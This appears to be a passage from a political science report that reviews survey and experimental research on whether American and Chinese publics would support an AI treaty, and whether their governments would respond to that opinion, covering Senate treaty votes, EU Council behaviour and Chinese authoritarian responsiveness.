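Chinese respondents hiding their opinions is probably a smaller problem here than in surveys about the Communist Party. Beijing publicly supports international AI governance, so national rules were not obviously the safe answer. Respondents had more reason to say they preferred governments to technology firms, whatever they really thought, so the 10.5-point effect may be too high.

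### Whether more alarm would help

Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a much stronger preference for safety over innovation, as did those who found its effects unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally. But how risky people thought AI was made little difference to whether they preferred national or international rules. This suggests that campaigners who warn about AI in the hope of building support for a treaty would mainly increase support for safety rules.

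That choice depended more on attitudes to sovereignty. Before the experiment, respondents said whether their country should work with others on global problems even if it meant giving up some sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly preferred international rules for AI, while those who disagreed had almost no preference. A campaign that persuades people AI is dangerous might therefore leave them wanting only stricter national laws.

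These comparisons combine all seven countries, so they do not show that Chinese internationalists want international AI rules. They are also between people who already held different views, and someone who becomes worried because of a campaign may not think like someone who was always worried.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 respondents who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 who had none of these. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller in the first group, and the effect of government authorship was 8.6 points larger. The two groups did not differ significantly on national and international rules. If officials resemble other well-off professionals, they may care less about AI safety than the public does, but these respondents were not the people who would negotiate or approve a treaty.

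### Who should lead an agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would have to overcome distrust on both sides. In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (2026), Xiaojun Li, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, used parallel surveys to compare how much each public trusted the bodies involved in governing AI. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. In Li's 2025 talk on the study, *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals*, the question was specifically whom people trusted to lead global efforts.

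Americans and Chinese each trust the other's government least, and this shared distrust makes agreement harder. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give both governments seats on its executive council, so each public would see the government it distrusts most helping to run the system. The distrust need not lead either public to reject a treaty, but it would probably make both insist on strict inspections.

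Li also found that people who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation had more trust in a wide range of bodies, including the rival government. Li suggests stressing shared benefits to narrow the gap in trust. That is awkward for a campaign built on warnings, because the people most worried about AI are the most eager for safety rules but may also be less willing to trust the other country to follow them.

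A neutral body might make an agreement easier to accept. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, China, Britain, Germany, Japan and India between June and August 2024. Their conjoint experiment comes closer to a treaty because respondents chose between proposals for a global agreement. The proposals varied in four ways:

- the number of participating countries, from 40 to 160 out of 195;
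- who led the drafting: the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil;
- whether enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent;
- the subject: user data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risks in general.

Respondents most clearly preferred agreements with many participants. They also favoured some form of enforcement and leadership by the United Nations, a preference Gallego and colleagues report across the countries. The support for enforcement is encouraging, but the preference for many participants is less helpful to advocates of a deal between Washington and Beijing, because even the smallest agreement in the experiment had 40 members.

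These findings are averages across six countries, except for the preference for the United Nations. On average, respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's sample also favour international rules, but the American and Chinese respondents do not. Chinese or American respondents could likewise be more reluctant about foreign enforcement than the averages from Gallego and colleagues suggest.

Proposals about user data won the most support in the experiment, even though respondents most often named weapons and job losses as their main concerns, ahead of existential risk. Gallego and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that people may expect governance to work better for data. So even if Americans and Chinese came to share a fear of losing control of AI, they might prefer an agreement on something easier to regulate.

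Support could also fall once opponents began to argue about costs. In the same six countries, Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation* tested arguments about AI's risks, the costs of regulation, and ways to manage AI without government. All three kinds of argument changed opinion in most of the countries, but the arguments about costs reduced support the most in most policy areas. The costs of an AI treaty would be large and easy to describe, especially those to workers and investors in the industry.

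In general surveys of foreign policy, Americans and Chinese give similar answers about cooperation but different ones about leadership. *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* (Smeltz and Dong) reports that in 2025, 60% of Americans and 61% of Chinese wanted a mix of cooperation with the other country and limits on its power. But 41% of Chinese respondents wanted their country to be the dominant world leader, and 48% wanted it to share leadership. When the Chicago Council last asked Americans, in 2023, 22% chose dominance and 66% shared leadership. The American surveys were online and the Chinese one was by telephone, which may explain part of the difference. Still, many Chinese who favour cooperation might object to a treaty that kept the United States ahead.

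### How talk of broken promises reduces support

Survey experiments on trade agreements suggest how opponents could use distrust against an AI treaty. *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade* (Schweinberger, 2022) reports experiments with 4,181 people in the two countries in November 2020. Respondents read that their government was considering a new trade agreement. At random, the text described the partner as an ally or an adversary, named it as the rival country, or did not identify it. The text also said that the partner had kept its earlier trade promises, said that it had broken them, or did not mention its record. In every version, the partner promised to honour the new agreement.

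A partner's record of broken promises reduced Americans' support for signing by about 30%, compared with no stated record. A good record raised support by much less. The two records moved Chinese support in the same directions, but the difference between the effects was smaller. Chinese support was also nearly 50% higher to begin with. People in both countries considered a partner that had broken its promises less trustworthy, and Americans reacted somewhat more strongly.

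The partner's identity mattered much less when its record was bad. When no record was stated, Americans were more willing to sign with an ally than with China, but that difference was no longer significant after they read that the partner had broken promises. Every version included a new promise, so making one did not repair the damage.

A second experiment shows that broken promises on subjects other than trade also reduce support for a trade agreement. Americans chose between pairs of trade agreements with partners whose records varied in several areas. They chose about 58% of the agreements whose partner had kept its trade promises and about 44% of those whose partner had broken them. The figures were 55% and 45% for military promises, and 54% and 45% for human rights promises. Promises about culture and the environment mattered less. An American senator could therefore attack an AI treaty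 by citing China's record on other subjects, without any evidence that it would cheat on AI.

Chinese opponents of a treaty would have similar arguments. Schweinberger notes that Chinese media accused the United States of breaking its own commitments to free trade when it raised tariffs. The experiments may exaggerate how much such accusations would matter in a real debate, because respondents answered immediately, without hearing anyone dispute them. A treaty's supporters could reply that inspections reduce the need for trust.

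### What people think others believe

People may also hesitate to support a treaty because they underestimate how many others want one. In *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (2017), Mildenberger and Tingley used six surveys from 2014 to 2016 to study second-order beliefs, or what people think others believe. They reasoned that when an action requires sacrifice and works only if others join in, people's willingness to act depends on what they expect others to do.

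The surveys included two national samples of 1,815 and 2,073 Americans and a sample of 1,659 Chinese. The Chinese respondents said whether China should sign a treaty requiring it to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 90% by 2050, then estimated what percentage of Chinese people would agree that it should. They underestimated support for the treaty and for other climate statements. Americans underestimated how many other Americans believed in climate change. In both countries, people who disagreed with a statement gave lower estimates of public agreement than those who agreed.

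Each public also underestimated concern about the climate in the other country, although the American evidence comes from 1,131 online workers who were not a representative sample of the population. In a survey of just over 100 senior congressional staff, both supporters and opponents of regulating carbon dioxide underestimated how many Americans supported it. Staff who misjudge voters in this way may not notice that a majority favours a treaty.

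Mildenberger and Tingley tested whether correcting such a mistake raised support. They told a random group of Americans that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening, a figure from their own Chinese survey. Support for the 2014 climate agreement between the two countries rose by 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was statistically significant but small, and smaller still among conservatives. They did not run the experiment in China.

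The correction concerned a belief about the climate and included no information about whether the Chinese would accept limits on their own emissions. Americans had doubts about that. While 64% of them expected the United States to meet its goals under the agreement, only 47% expected China to.

Telling people about opinion in the other country helps build support for a treaty only if that opinion is more favourable than they had assumed. An American might be reassured to learn that Chinese people want AI regulated as much as Americans do. But they might become less willing to support a treaty after learning that the Chinese public barely prefers safety to innovation and leans towards national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask respondents to guess what people elsewhere wanted, so their survey cannot show which of these findings would surprise people.

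### How far the two publics agree

None of these studies shows that Americans and Chinese share a view on an AI agreement. Both publics think that AI needs rules and that governments should write them, but they disagree about how much those rules should put safety ahead of innovation. Their support for international rules is also too weak to assume that it would survive an argument over costs or Chinese compliance.

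In a better test, researchers would show Americans and Chinese the same draft treaties between their countries in a conjoint experiment, and ask which version they preferred and whether each was acceptable. This would show whether any version had majority support in both countries. Researchers could also ask respondents in each country to guess the other country's answers, and show some of them the real answers.

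| Level of agreement | Shown | Contradicted | Not asked in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same worry | Both publics want AI regulated (Lundgren and Tallberg) | Equal alarm: Chinese respondents were the most optimistic of the seven countries | Whether both fear losing control of AI enough to accept a large cost |
| Same policy | Both prefer rules written by governments to rules written by firms | An equal priority for safety, which is strong among Americans and negligible among Chinese; a shared preference for international rules | Whether both would slow development or limit frontier training |
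| Same treaty | Only a general preference for agreements led by the United Nations (Gallego and colleagues) | Nothing directly, though each public trusts the other's government least (Li) | Whether majorities in both countries would accept the same limits, inspectors and penalties |

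## Whether elected governments follow opinion on foreign policy

Even if Americans came to want a specific treaty with China, their government might not act on that wish. Scholars once broadly agreed with Walter Lippmann and Gabriel Almond that public opinion on foreign policy was volatile, lacked structure and had little influence on decision-makers. *Foreign Policy and the Electoral Connection* (Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues, 2006) reviews later studies that found people's views steadier and more coherent. Researchers still disagree about how much those views influence policy.

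### How often policy matches opinion

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, studied questions that pollsters had asked Americans more than once between 1935 and 1979. They identified 357 significant changes in opinion and checked which way policy had moved by a year after the later survey. In about a third of the cases, it had not moved. In the rest, policy had moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance. This method makes governments look more responsive, because it counts a tiny step in the popular direction as much as a large one.

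The political scientist Alan Monroe compared what most people wanted with what the government then did. On issues from 1960 to 1979, policy agreed with the majority 63% of the time. In *Public Opinion and Public Policy, 1980–1993* (1998), he found that the figure had dropped to 55%.

Such an average includes many cases in which the majority supported existing policy and the government only had to leave it unchanged. An AI treaty would be a change. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes and recorded whether the government adopted each one within four years of the survey that asked about it. The government adopted about 30% of proposals with narrow majority support, and only about 43% of those that 80% of the public favoured.

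The 43% figure can't be taken as a treaty's chance of success, because most of the proposals concerned domestic policy and few needed a foreign government's consent. But it does show that a large majority in a poll is far from a guarantee of success, even when Washington can act alone.

### Whose opinion counts

Gilens and Page are better known for finding that the affluent and business groups had substantial influence on policy, while average citizens had almost none. Their analysis considered together the views of average citizens (people in the middle of the income distribution), the views of the affluent (those at the 90th percentile), and the positions of business groups and mass-membership organisations.

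Critics replied that the affluent and the middle class usually want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. Where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time. Gilens and Page have rejected the criticism, and the dispute continues.

Both sides can be right about their own numbers. Suppose that affluent and average Americans agree on 900 proposals out of 1,000, and that the government always does what the affluent want. Average citizens would then get what they wanted on at least 900 proposals, even though the government had ignored them. Policy would be highly congruent with their opinion without being responsive to it. The danger for a treaty campaign is that its treaty is among the other 100 proposals, on which the two groups disagree. An AI treaty could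 be, because in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, well-off professionals gave less weight to AI safety than people with less education and income did.

In foreign policy the public seems to have even less influence. Jacobs and Page (2005), in *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?*, used three decades of surveys to compare the preferences of American policymakers with those of business leaders, experts, organised labour and the general public. Business leaders with international interests had the strongest and most consistent influence. Experts came next, although business may have influenced them. Labour had a smaller effect. The public had considerably less influence, except under particular conditions. The pattern was similar for economic, military and diplomatic issues.

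Page had found in 1983 that opinion often led policy. His later result with Jacobs is less encouraging, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to. The earlier study compared policy with public opinion alone, so if business leaders and the public changed their minds together, it would have attributed the business leaders' influence to the public. The later study measured what policymakers said they wanted, and an official who privately agrees with business leaders may still give way to voters when making a decision.

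In *Corporate Political Power and US Foreign Policy, 1981-2002*, Luther-Davies, Doniec and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the 295 foreign-policy questions in Gilens and Page's data. They added the positions of the Council on Foreign Relations, which brings business leaders, experts and officials together to discuss policy. The preferences of the affluent and of the Council predicted what the government did, while those of interest groups did not. Luther-Davies and colleagues take this as evidence of corporate influence, because companies help to fund the Council and their executives sit on its study groups. But Council members have often held senior government posts, so the Council and the government may agree because they draw on the same people. Under either explanation, persuading a few hundred foreign-policy specialists might achieve more than persuading millions of voters.

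### How senators voted on two arms control treaties

American voters influence treaties most directly through the Senate. Jeong (2020), in *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification*, tested whether senators' votes on two arms control treaties matched opinion in their states. The treaties were New START, the 2010 agreement with Russia on nuclear weapons, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999.

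National polls are too small to measure opinion state by state, so Jeong estimated how support varied with sex, age, race, education and the politics of each state, then used census figures to calculate support in each state. For example, if 60% of a state's adults belonged to groups in which half supported the treaty, and 40% to groups in which three quarters did, the state's estimate would be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 75% = 60%.

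Support for New START ranged from about 57% in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80% in Hawaii and Connecticut. Every state had a majority in favour, so the senators who voted no, all of them Republicans, went against majority opinion in their states. Senators were still more likely to vote no where support was weaker. Their votes were therefore responsive to public opinion in the statistical sense, but many were not congruent with what their states wanted.

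Jeong then asked whether opinion still mattered after allowing for how conservative each senator was. If *p* is the probability of a yes vote, the model is

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* × (state opinion) + *c* × (senator's conservatism) + *d* × (seat on the Foreign Relations Committee).

The coefficient *b* measures the link between state opinion and the vote. It was large when Jeong left the senators' conservatism out of the model, but statistically indistinguishable from zero when the model included their conservatism.

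| Treaty | *b* without senators' conservatism | *b* with it | Correlation of state opinion with senators' conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, 2010 | 1.49 | 0.10 | −0.68 |
| Test ban, 1999 | 0.87 | 0.35 | −0.40 |

Jeong concludes that public opinion affects senators' votes indirectly. Voters choose senators who broadly share their outlook, and those senators then vote by their own convictions, which tend to match opinion in their states. That is plausible, but the method exaggerates the match. Jeong used each state's Republican vote for president to help estimate its opinion of the treaty, and states that vote Republican also elect conservative senators, so the method itself produces some of the correlation.

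If Jeong is right, opinion on an AI treaty would affect the Senate mainly through elections, and slowly, because only about a third of seats are contested every two years. A surge of support in the months before a vote would change few sitting senators' minds. However, the study may miss influence that opinion had before a treaty reached the Senate. Presidents rarely submit a treaty that lacks overwhelming support, so opinion may sometimes have decided whether there was a vote.

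### European governments voting in Brussels

The European Union is a closer parallel to international bargaining, because its governments have to agree on common rules. Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil (2016), in *Government responsiveness in the European Union*, studied votes in the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on European laws, from January 1999 to October 2011. They compared each government's votes with how its public had felt about EU membership six months earlier. They left out areas such as farming and the single market, where the EU already had firm authority, and focused on laws likely to extend its powers.

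Governments voted no or abstained more often when their voters were more sceptical of the EU. The result hardly changed when Hagemann and colleagues allowed for the positions of the parties in power, so the pattern did not arise only because sceptical voters elected sceptical governments. Ministers seem to have adjusted their votes to public opinion during their terms, with the next election in mind.

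The effect was small. A typical movement of opinion within a country changed the probability of an opposing vote by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points when political parties paid more attention to Europe. Governments opposed 1.33% of the laws in the sample, so this means one to three extra opposing votes per thousand, on top of about thirteen.

Those votes did not change the laws either, since every proposal that came to a vote eventually passed. Hagemann and colleagues call the behaviour "signal responsiveness" because governments were showing voters where they stood. In September 2011, for instance, Spain voted against higher road tolls for lorries. It lost, but the Spanish press reported its opposition. An American president could respond similarly to public worry about AI, with a speech or a joint statement that placed no limits on anyone.

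The study also measured responsiveness to people who wanted less international authority. Its findings show that voters can make a government more reluctant to cooperate, but not that they can push a reluctant government into an agreement. Hagemann and colleagues chose the EU because it was the most likely place to find governments responding to opinion at the international level, so the effect may be even weaker elsewhere.

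### Why correlations do not show who leads

A president who signed a popular AI treaty might have followed the polls or persuaded the public first. An accident at an AI company could also have alarmed voters and officials without either influencing the other.

The order in which opinion and policy change is weak evidence of which caused the other. If opinion changed in January and policy in June, the government may have been preparing the public since the previous autumn. Leaders also act on what they expect voters to think at the next election, so a policy can come before the opinion it responds to. Adding more variables to a statistical model also has limits, because it is hard to separate the effects of variables that overlap as closely as state opinion and senators' ideology.

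Jeong also tried to test whether senators influenced public opinion. On 16 November 2010 Jon Kyl, a Republican leader in the Senate, said he did not think the Senate could complete New START before the new Congress. Republican leaders had not opposed the treaty until then. In CNN's polls, support among Republican voters was 59% just before the statement and 50% a month later. Jeong found that the drop was not statistically significant after controlling for other characteristics, and concluded that senators were unlikely to have shaped opinion, at least in the short run. But given the margin of error, the test does not rule out a fall of up to about ten points relative to other voters.

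### Telling legislators what the public thinks

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who hears what. In *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* (2020), Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo described an imaginary crisis to members of the Israeli parliament. They told some, chosen at random, that the public favoured military action and told others that the public opposed it. Those told that the public was in favour were more willing to use force. The legislators also expected a government that defied the public to suffer serious political damage.

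That expectation had some basis, since security policy influenced Israeli and American citizens' choices between parties or candidates as much as economic and religious policy did in a companion conjoint experiment. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia ran a similar test on British members of parliament in *Does Public Opinion Affect the Preferences of Foreign Policy Leaders?* (2022) and found that information about public opinion on a military question also changed the MPs' own preferences.

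These experiments are the best evidence that public opinion can cause elected politicians to change position on security. But parliaments are small and few members answer surveys, so researchers can estimate the size of the effect only roughly. The legislators were also responding to a hypothetical case, and their answers had no consequences for them. Politicians may want to appear attentive to the public even in an anonymous survey.

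Decisions to use force and decisions on an AI treaty both concern national security, depend partly on secret information and could prove disastrous if leaders misjudge an adversary. But a military crisis is sudden and fills the news, and voters soon see how it turns out, while treaty talks can last for years and most of the argument is over details that few people follow. A treaty also needs the other side's consent, which the use of force does not. And a training limit would impose heavy losses on particular companies, which could lobby against it throughout the negotiations, whereas the legislators in these experiments faced no lobbyists.

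They also had a plain statement of what the public wanted, which politicians usually lack. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state-level American politicians to estimate opinion in their own districts on nine issues for *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018). Both Democrats and Republicans thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than they actually were. One possible reason is that conservative voters contacted politicians more often.

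The nine issues were domestic, but Washington's foreign-policy specialists may be no better informed about public opinion. *Corporatist Foreign Policy and the Disregard for Public Opinion*, a post on the blog of the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com, describes a study in which Benjamin Page and Marshall Bouton asked such specialists what the public thought about 11 international questions, and they were right about two.

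Misjudgments like these support PauseAI's emphasis on letters and meetings. If the people who write to Congress about AI and China mostly want to win the race, their representatives will probably think that most voters do too.

### How signing a treaty changes opinion

Public opinion also responds to what governments do. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2020) tested this with the Paris Agreement on climate change, which lets each country set its own target and has no penalties for missing it. In late 2018, 2,230 Americans read about an imagined future in which the United States either joined the agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25% within ten years, or refused to join.

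Respondents then compared policies two at a time. The pledge raised support for a 25% cut in emissions, at a cost of $32 a month to the average household, from 64% to 78% when the alternative was doing nothing. When the alternative was a 10% cut for $10 a month, the pledge raised support for the larger cut from 36% to 65%.

Republicans' views shifted at least as much as anyone else's. The share of Republicans who preferred the 25% cut to doing nothing rose from 46% without a pledge to 66% with one. Among Democrats, it rose from 76% to 86%.

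A second experiment varied the cost of the 25% cut. At $16 a month, most people preferred it to the cheaper 10% cut whether or not there was a pledge. At $128, most rejected it either way. At $64, the pledge raised support from 27% to 63%. The pledge therefore made the most difference when the cost was moderate. Nobody knows what a limit on AI training would cost households, but that cost could determine whether signing a treaty would increase public support for it.

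A third experiment changed the size of the pledge. The table combines its results with those of the first.

| What the United States had pledged | Prefer a 25% cut to a 10% cut | Prefer a 25% cut to no action | Prefer a 10% cut to no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 64% | 74% |
| A 10% cut | 28% | 76% | 84% |
| A 25% cut | 65% | 78% | 75% |
| A 30% cut | 57% | 69% | 71% |

People were less willing to choose the ambitious policy after a modest pledge than after no pledge, because the cheaper policy was enough to keep the country's word. An excessive pledge was less effective than an accurate one, because both policies would break it. If AI works the same way, a weak first agreement with China, such as one on voluntary testing, could reduce American support for a limit on training. It could also increase support for doing something, which would please campaigners who see a weak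 agreement as a first step.

The pledges in the experiments had some advantages that real ones lack. Respondents read a reminder of which policies would honour the promise and which would violate it. They did not hear any politician call the promise a mistake, and they were not told whether other countries were keeping theirs. Under an AI treaty with China, many Americans would first ask whether China was keeping its promise.

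Other research suggests similar but smaller effects. Chilton and Linos, in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, review experiments in which some respondents are told that a policy would break international law. In American studies, this information moves opinion towards compliance by 4 to 20 percentage points. One study found that Americans were about 6% less likely to support torture after reading that it would violate the country's commitments. Results abroad are more mixed, with some backlash in countries where international law is a partisan issue. Chilton and Linos also doubt that every such shift would affect what governments do, because voters may not care enough about the policy for politicians to worry.

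Leaders can also turn their supporters against an agreement by leaving it. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026), by the political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate, describes their survey experiment from just before Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. Americans read either that experts expected the United States to leave the Paris Agreement, that experts expected it to stay, or that the outcome was uncertain. Those told to expect withdrawal supported the agreement less, and the effect was particularly clear among Republicans.

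Arias and Bassan-Nygate questioned some of the same people again after Trump announced the withdrawal. Support for the agreement among Republicans had fallen by 9.3 percentage points. Everyone had heard the news by then, so there was no comparison group, and other things Trump did in his first weeks in office could have caused the fall. But the fall is consistent with the experiment, and it is about as large as the drop CNN recorded among Republicans after Kyl's statement in 2010.

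Withdrawal, or the prospect of it, did little to change what Americans believed about climate change itself. In a parallel experiment in Argentina, people who read that their own country might leave also became less supportive of the agreement, and slightly less concerned about the climate. News of the American withdrawal had no meaningful effect on Argentine support. Leaders therefore seem to influence what their followers think of an agreement more than what they think of the underlying danger, and to have little influence on publics abroad.

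A poll on an AI treaty taken before a president takes a position is therefore a poor guide to opinion afterwards. If the president opposed the treaty, some of its supporters in the president's own party would probably turn against it. If the president signed it, most Americans might come to support it, even if earlier polls had shown no majority. In the climate experiment, most Americans preferred the costlier policy only after the pledge.

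### When a government is likely to respond

The European data give the clearest evidence that salience matters. Hagemann and colleagues measured how much space political parties gave to European integration in their manifestos. Governments' votes followed opinion more closely when that space had grown over the previous two years, and the link nearly disappeared when it had shrunk. Few American voters ranked AI among their top issues in mid-2026, so an AI treaty is closer to the case where the link is weak. That could change quickly after an accident, or if the parties began to compete over AI.

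Issues rarely become more salient on their own. De Vries and colleagues argue that discontent with international cooperation has consequences only when political entrepreneurs, such as party leaders who see an advantage in the issue, mobilise it and voters can express it in an election or referendum. Their argument should also apply to demands for more cooperation. The United States holds no national referendums, so supporters of an AI treaty would need candidates willing to campaign on it. Organisation may also help. Jacobs and Page found that labour had a significant influence on foreign policy, while the general public had little. But the broader study by Gilens and Page found that mass-membership groups had little independent effect, so organising does not guarantee success.

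If businesses with international interests have the most influence on American foreign policy, a treaty has far better prospects when they welcome or ignore it than when they oppose it. Arms control with Russia threatened few large companies, yet Republican leaders still bargained for money to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. Frontier AI companies would have much more to lose from a limit on training. They might still accept one that bound their Chinese competitors equally, and if they disagreed among themselves, voters would have more influence.

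A government also has to know what its voters want. Members of Congress would learn more from surveys of their own states about a specific treaty than from national polls on AI safety, though the results might not be what the surveys' sponsors hoped for.

The idea that politicians follow opinion more closely when an election is near, because they have more to fear from voters, rests more on theory than on measurement. When William Roth, a Republican senator from Delaware who was up for re-election, voted against the test ban treaty in 1999, his Democratic colleague Joe Biden said, "Bingo! That's $200,000 worth of ads." With the midterms of November 2026 over, the next regular federal elections are in 2028. Trump cannot run in them, so any electoral pressure on the White House would have to come through his party's concern for its next candidate. About two-thirds of the senators who would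 vote on a treaty will not be on the ballot that year.

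## Whether the Chinese government follows opinion

Xi Jinping does not face competitive elections, but China's leaders still have reasons to find out what people want, and sometimes to give it to them. People can strike, march or ignore the government's orders, and protests that spread from city to city could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Leaders also lack the information that elections and a free press provide, so they rely largely on complaints to learn about problems such as a dishonest county government or a poisoned river. Finally, the Party claims to rule on the people's behalf, and that claim is harder to believe if the Party visibly ignores them.

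*Deescalating a Trade War* (Quek and Yeung 2026) collects signs that Beijing pays attention to public opinion. Chinese leaders read daily briefings on social media, and more than two million people reportedly work at monitoring public sentiment. In 2018 the government asked the public how it should answer Donald Trump's tariff threats, and it later cited public opinion to justify retaliating. None of this shows that the government follows opinion. The leadership may have decided to retaliate before it asked, and censors can also use information about what angers people to choose which posts to delete.

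### How county governments answer a request for help

Researchers often study authoritarian responsiveness by comparing what citizens want with what officials propose, but this cannot show whether one caused the other. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu ran a field experiment instead. They searched the government websites of China's 2,869 counties and urban districts for online forums, found 2,227, and posted a request on 2,103 of them.

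Each request came from an invented man with a common name. He and his wife had lost their jobs, and they had a sick mother and a son at school to support. His residential committee had told him that he was not eligible for Dibao, a cash benefit for people whose income falls below a local minimum, and he asked the county to help. A control group of counties received only this. For the others, Chen and colleagues added one of three statements at random:

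- people around him had the same problem, and if the county could not help, they would "try to figure out what we can do together";
- he would have to report the problem to higher officials;
- he was a long-standing Party member who had always followed its leadership.

They checked for replies 10 and 20 working days later. The percentages in the table are shares of the requests sent.

| Addition to the request | Requests sent | Any reply | Reply that anyone could read | Reply with detailed information |
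|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 519 | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| Hint of collective action | 525 | 42% | 32% | 25% |
| Threat to complain to superiors | 531 | 40% | 26% | 23% |
| Claim of Party loyalty | 528 | 36% | 25% | 18% |

The hint of collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points, or almost a third, and the threat to complain raised it by 8. The 4-point increase for Party loyalty was too small to distinguish from chance. The hint was so vague that most people who commented on the wording beforehand expected it to have no effect.

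Threats of collective action did the most to make county governments reply in public. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public answer reassures everyone who shares the grievance, whereas an official who fears a complaint to superiors would rather settle the matter quietly.

The experiment shows that pressure from ordinary people can change what Chinese officials do, but not exactly why. Local officials may fear unrest because it would damage their careers, in which case their superiors' power over them explains both effects. Or they may want to avoid the trouble that unrest causes. If they respond mainly to protect their careers, the experiment is little evidence of how the top leaders would behave on national policy, because there is no higher level of government to which people could report Xi.

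Answering this man also demanded much less of officials than signing a treaty would. They had only to spend a few minutes explaining an existing benefit, without having to grant it, change a policy or give up a technology that their government considers vital. Even after the hint of collective action, 58% of counties did not reply. The man spoke for one family and perhaps some neighbours, so the experiment measures how officials react to possible trouble, not how much weight they give to majority opinion.

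### Nationalist protest as a bargaining tool

Nationalist protest is the best-studied form of public pressure on Beijing's foreign policy. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that the government permits or suppresses such protests partly to influence foreign governments. Protests are hard to stop and may turn against the authorities, so by allowing them Beijing shows that making concessions would now cause it trouble at home. It can also stop them to show that it is willing to accept trouble at home for the sake of good relations. This gives Beijing some of the bargaining power that, in Putnam's account, dictatorships usually lack.

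Two crises with the United States illustrate the argument. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, and the authorities let crowds throw stones at the American embassy in Beijing. In April 2001, after a Chinese pilot died when his fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the authorities kept protesters off the streets, and the two governments negotiated the release of the American crew within two weeks. In her later book, summarised in ChinaFile's *Powerful Patriots*, Weiss applies the same reasoning to protests between 1978 and 2012.

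If Weiss is right, foreign governments struggle to tell whether public anger really constrains Beijing. Chinese officials often emphasise that popular nationalism limits their room to compromise, although the Party has extensive means of controlling opinion, as Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* points out. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that anger can help Beijing even when its leaders are secure and there are no street protests. Vivid hostility draws foreign attention to a threat, while the state's visible control over public anger reassures the other side that Beijing can hold back. On this account, a wave of online nationalism in 2012 helped China deter the Philippines from resisting its seizure of Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea.

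The tactic can also backfire. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports a survey in which experts from the Indo-Pacific region judged hypothetical crises between China and their own countries. Public threats, online outrage and street demonstrations made the experts think China more likely to use force and less likely to back down, but their own policy preferences generally moved against Beijing's interests.

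Public attention seems to affect how Beijing behaves in a crisis. The thesis *How Crisis Visibility Conditions Public Opinion Influence on Foreign Policy* found that the government escalated in highly visible crises, including the one over American politician Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, and showed restraint in a less visible one. A few cases cannot establish a rule, but these suggest that Chinese leaders would find it easier to make concessions on AI in quiet talks than after a public campaign had drawn attention to them.

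### What the public accepts as a reason to back down

Leaders can also reduce public hostility to a concession by explaining it well. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) reports a 2015 survey experiment in China that tested several explanations for backing down in an imaginary conflict with Japan. Four approaches helped reduce public hostility: threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, accepting United Nations mediation, and pointing to the economic costs of war. An American military threat tended to increase hostility, which made it harder for leaders to back down.

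Some of these explanations would suit an AI agreement better than others. Chinese leaders could present restraint as the choice of a peaceful country, or welcome a role for the United Nations. The economic argument would be harder to use, because limiting AI training has economic costs of its own. If Washington used threats to try to make Beijing sign, the finding on American threats suggests that Chinese opinion would become an obstacle.

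Tough language carries risks too, though fewer than one might expect. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one describing a hypothetical crisis and the other reminding respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, which is close to the audience cost that a democratic leader would face. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not act on. They were also more forgiving of restraint when the government promised success later.

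A Chinese leader could therefore criticise American AI policy loudly and still negotiate, as long as the criticism included no specific threat. These experiments are less helpful for judging whether a treaty would last, because they tested threats that leaders failed to carry out. People may react differently when their government secretly breaks a promise of restraint, and they may never hear of it.

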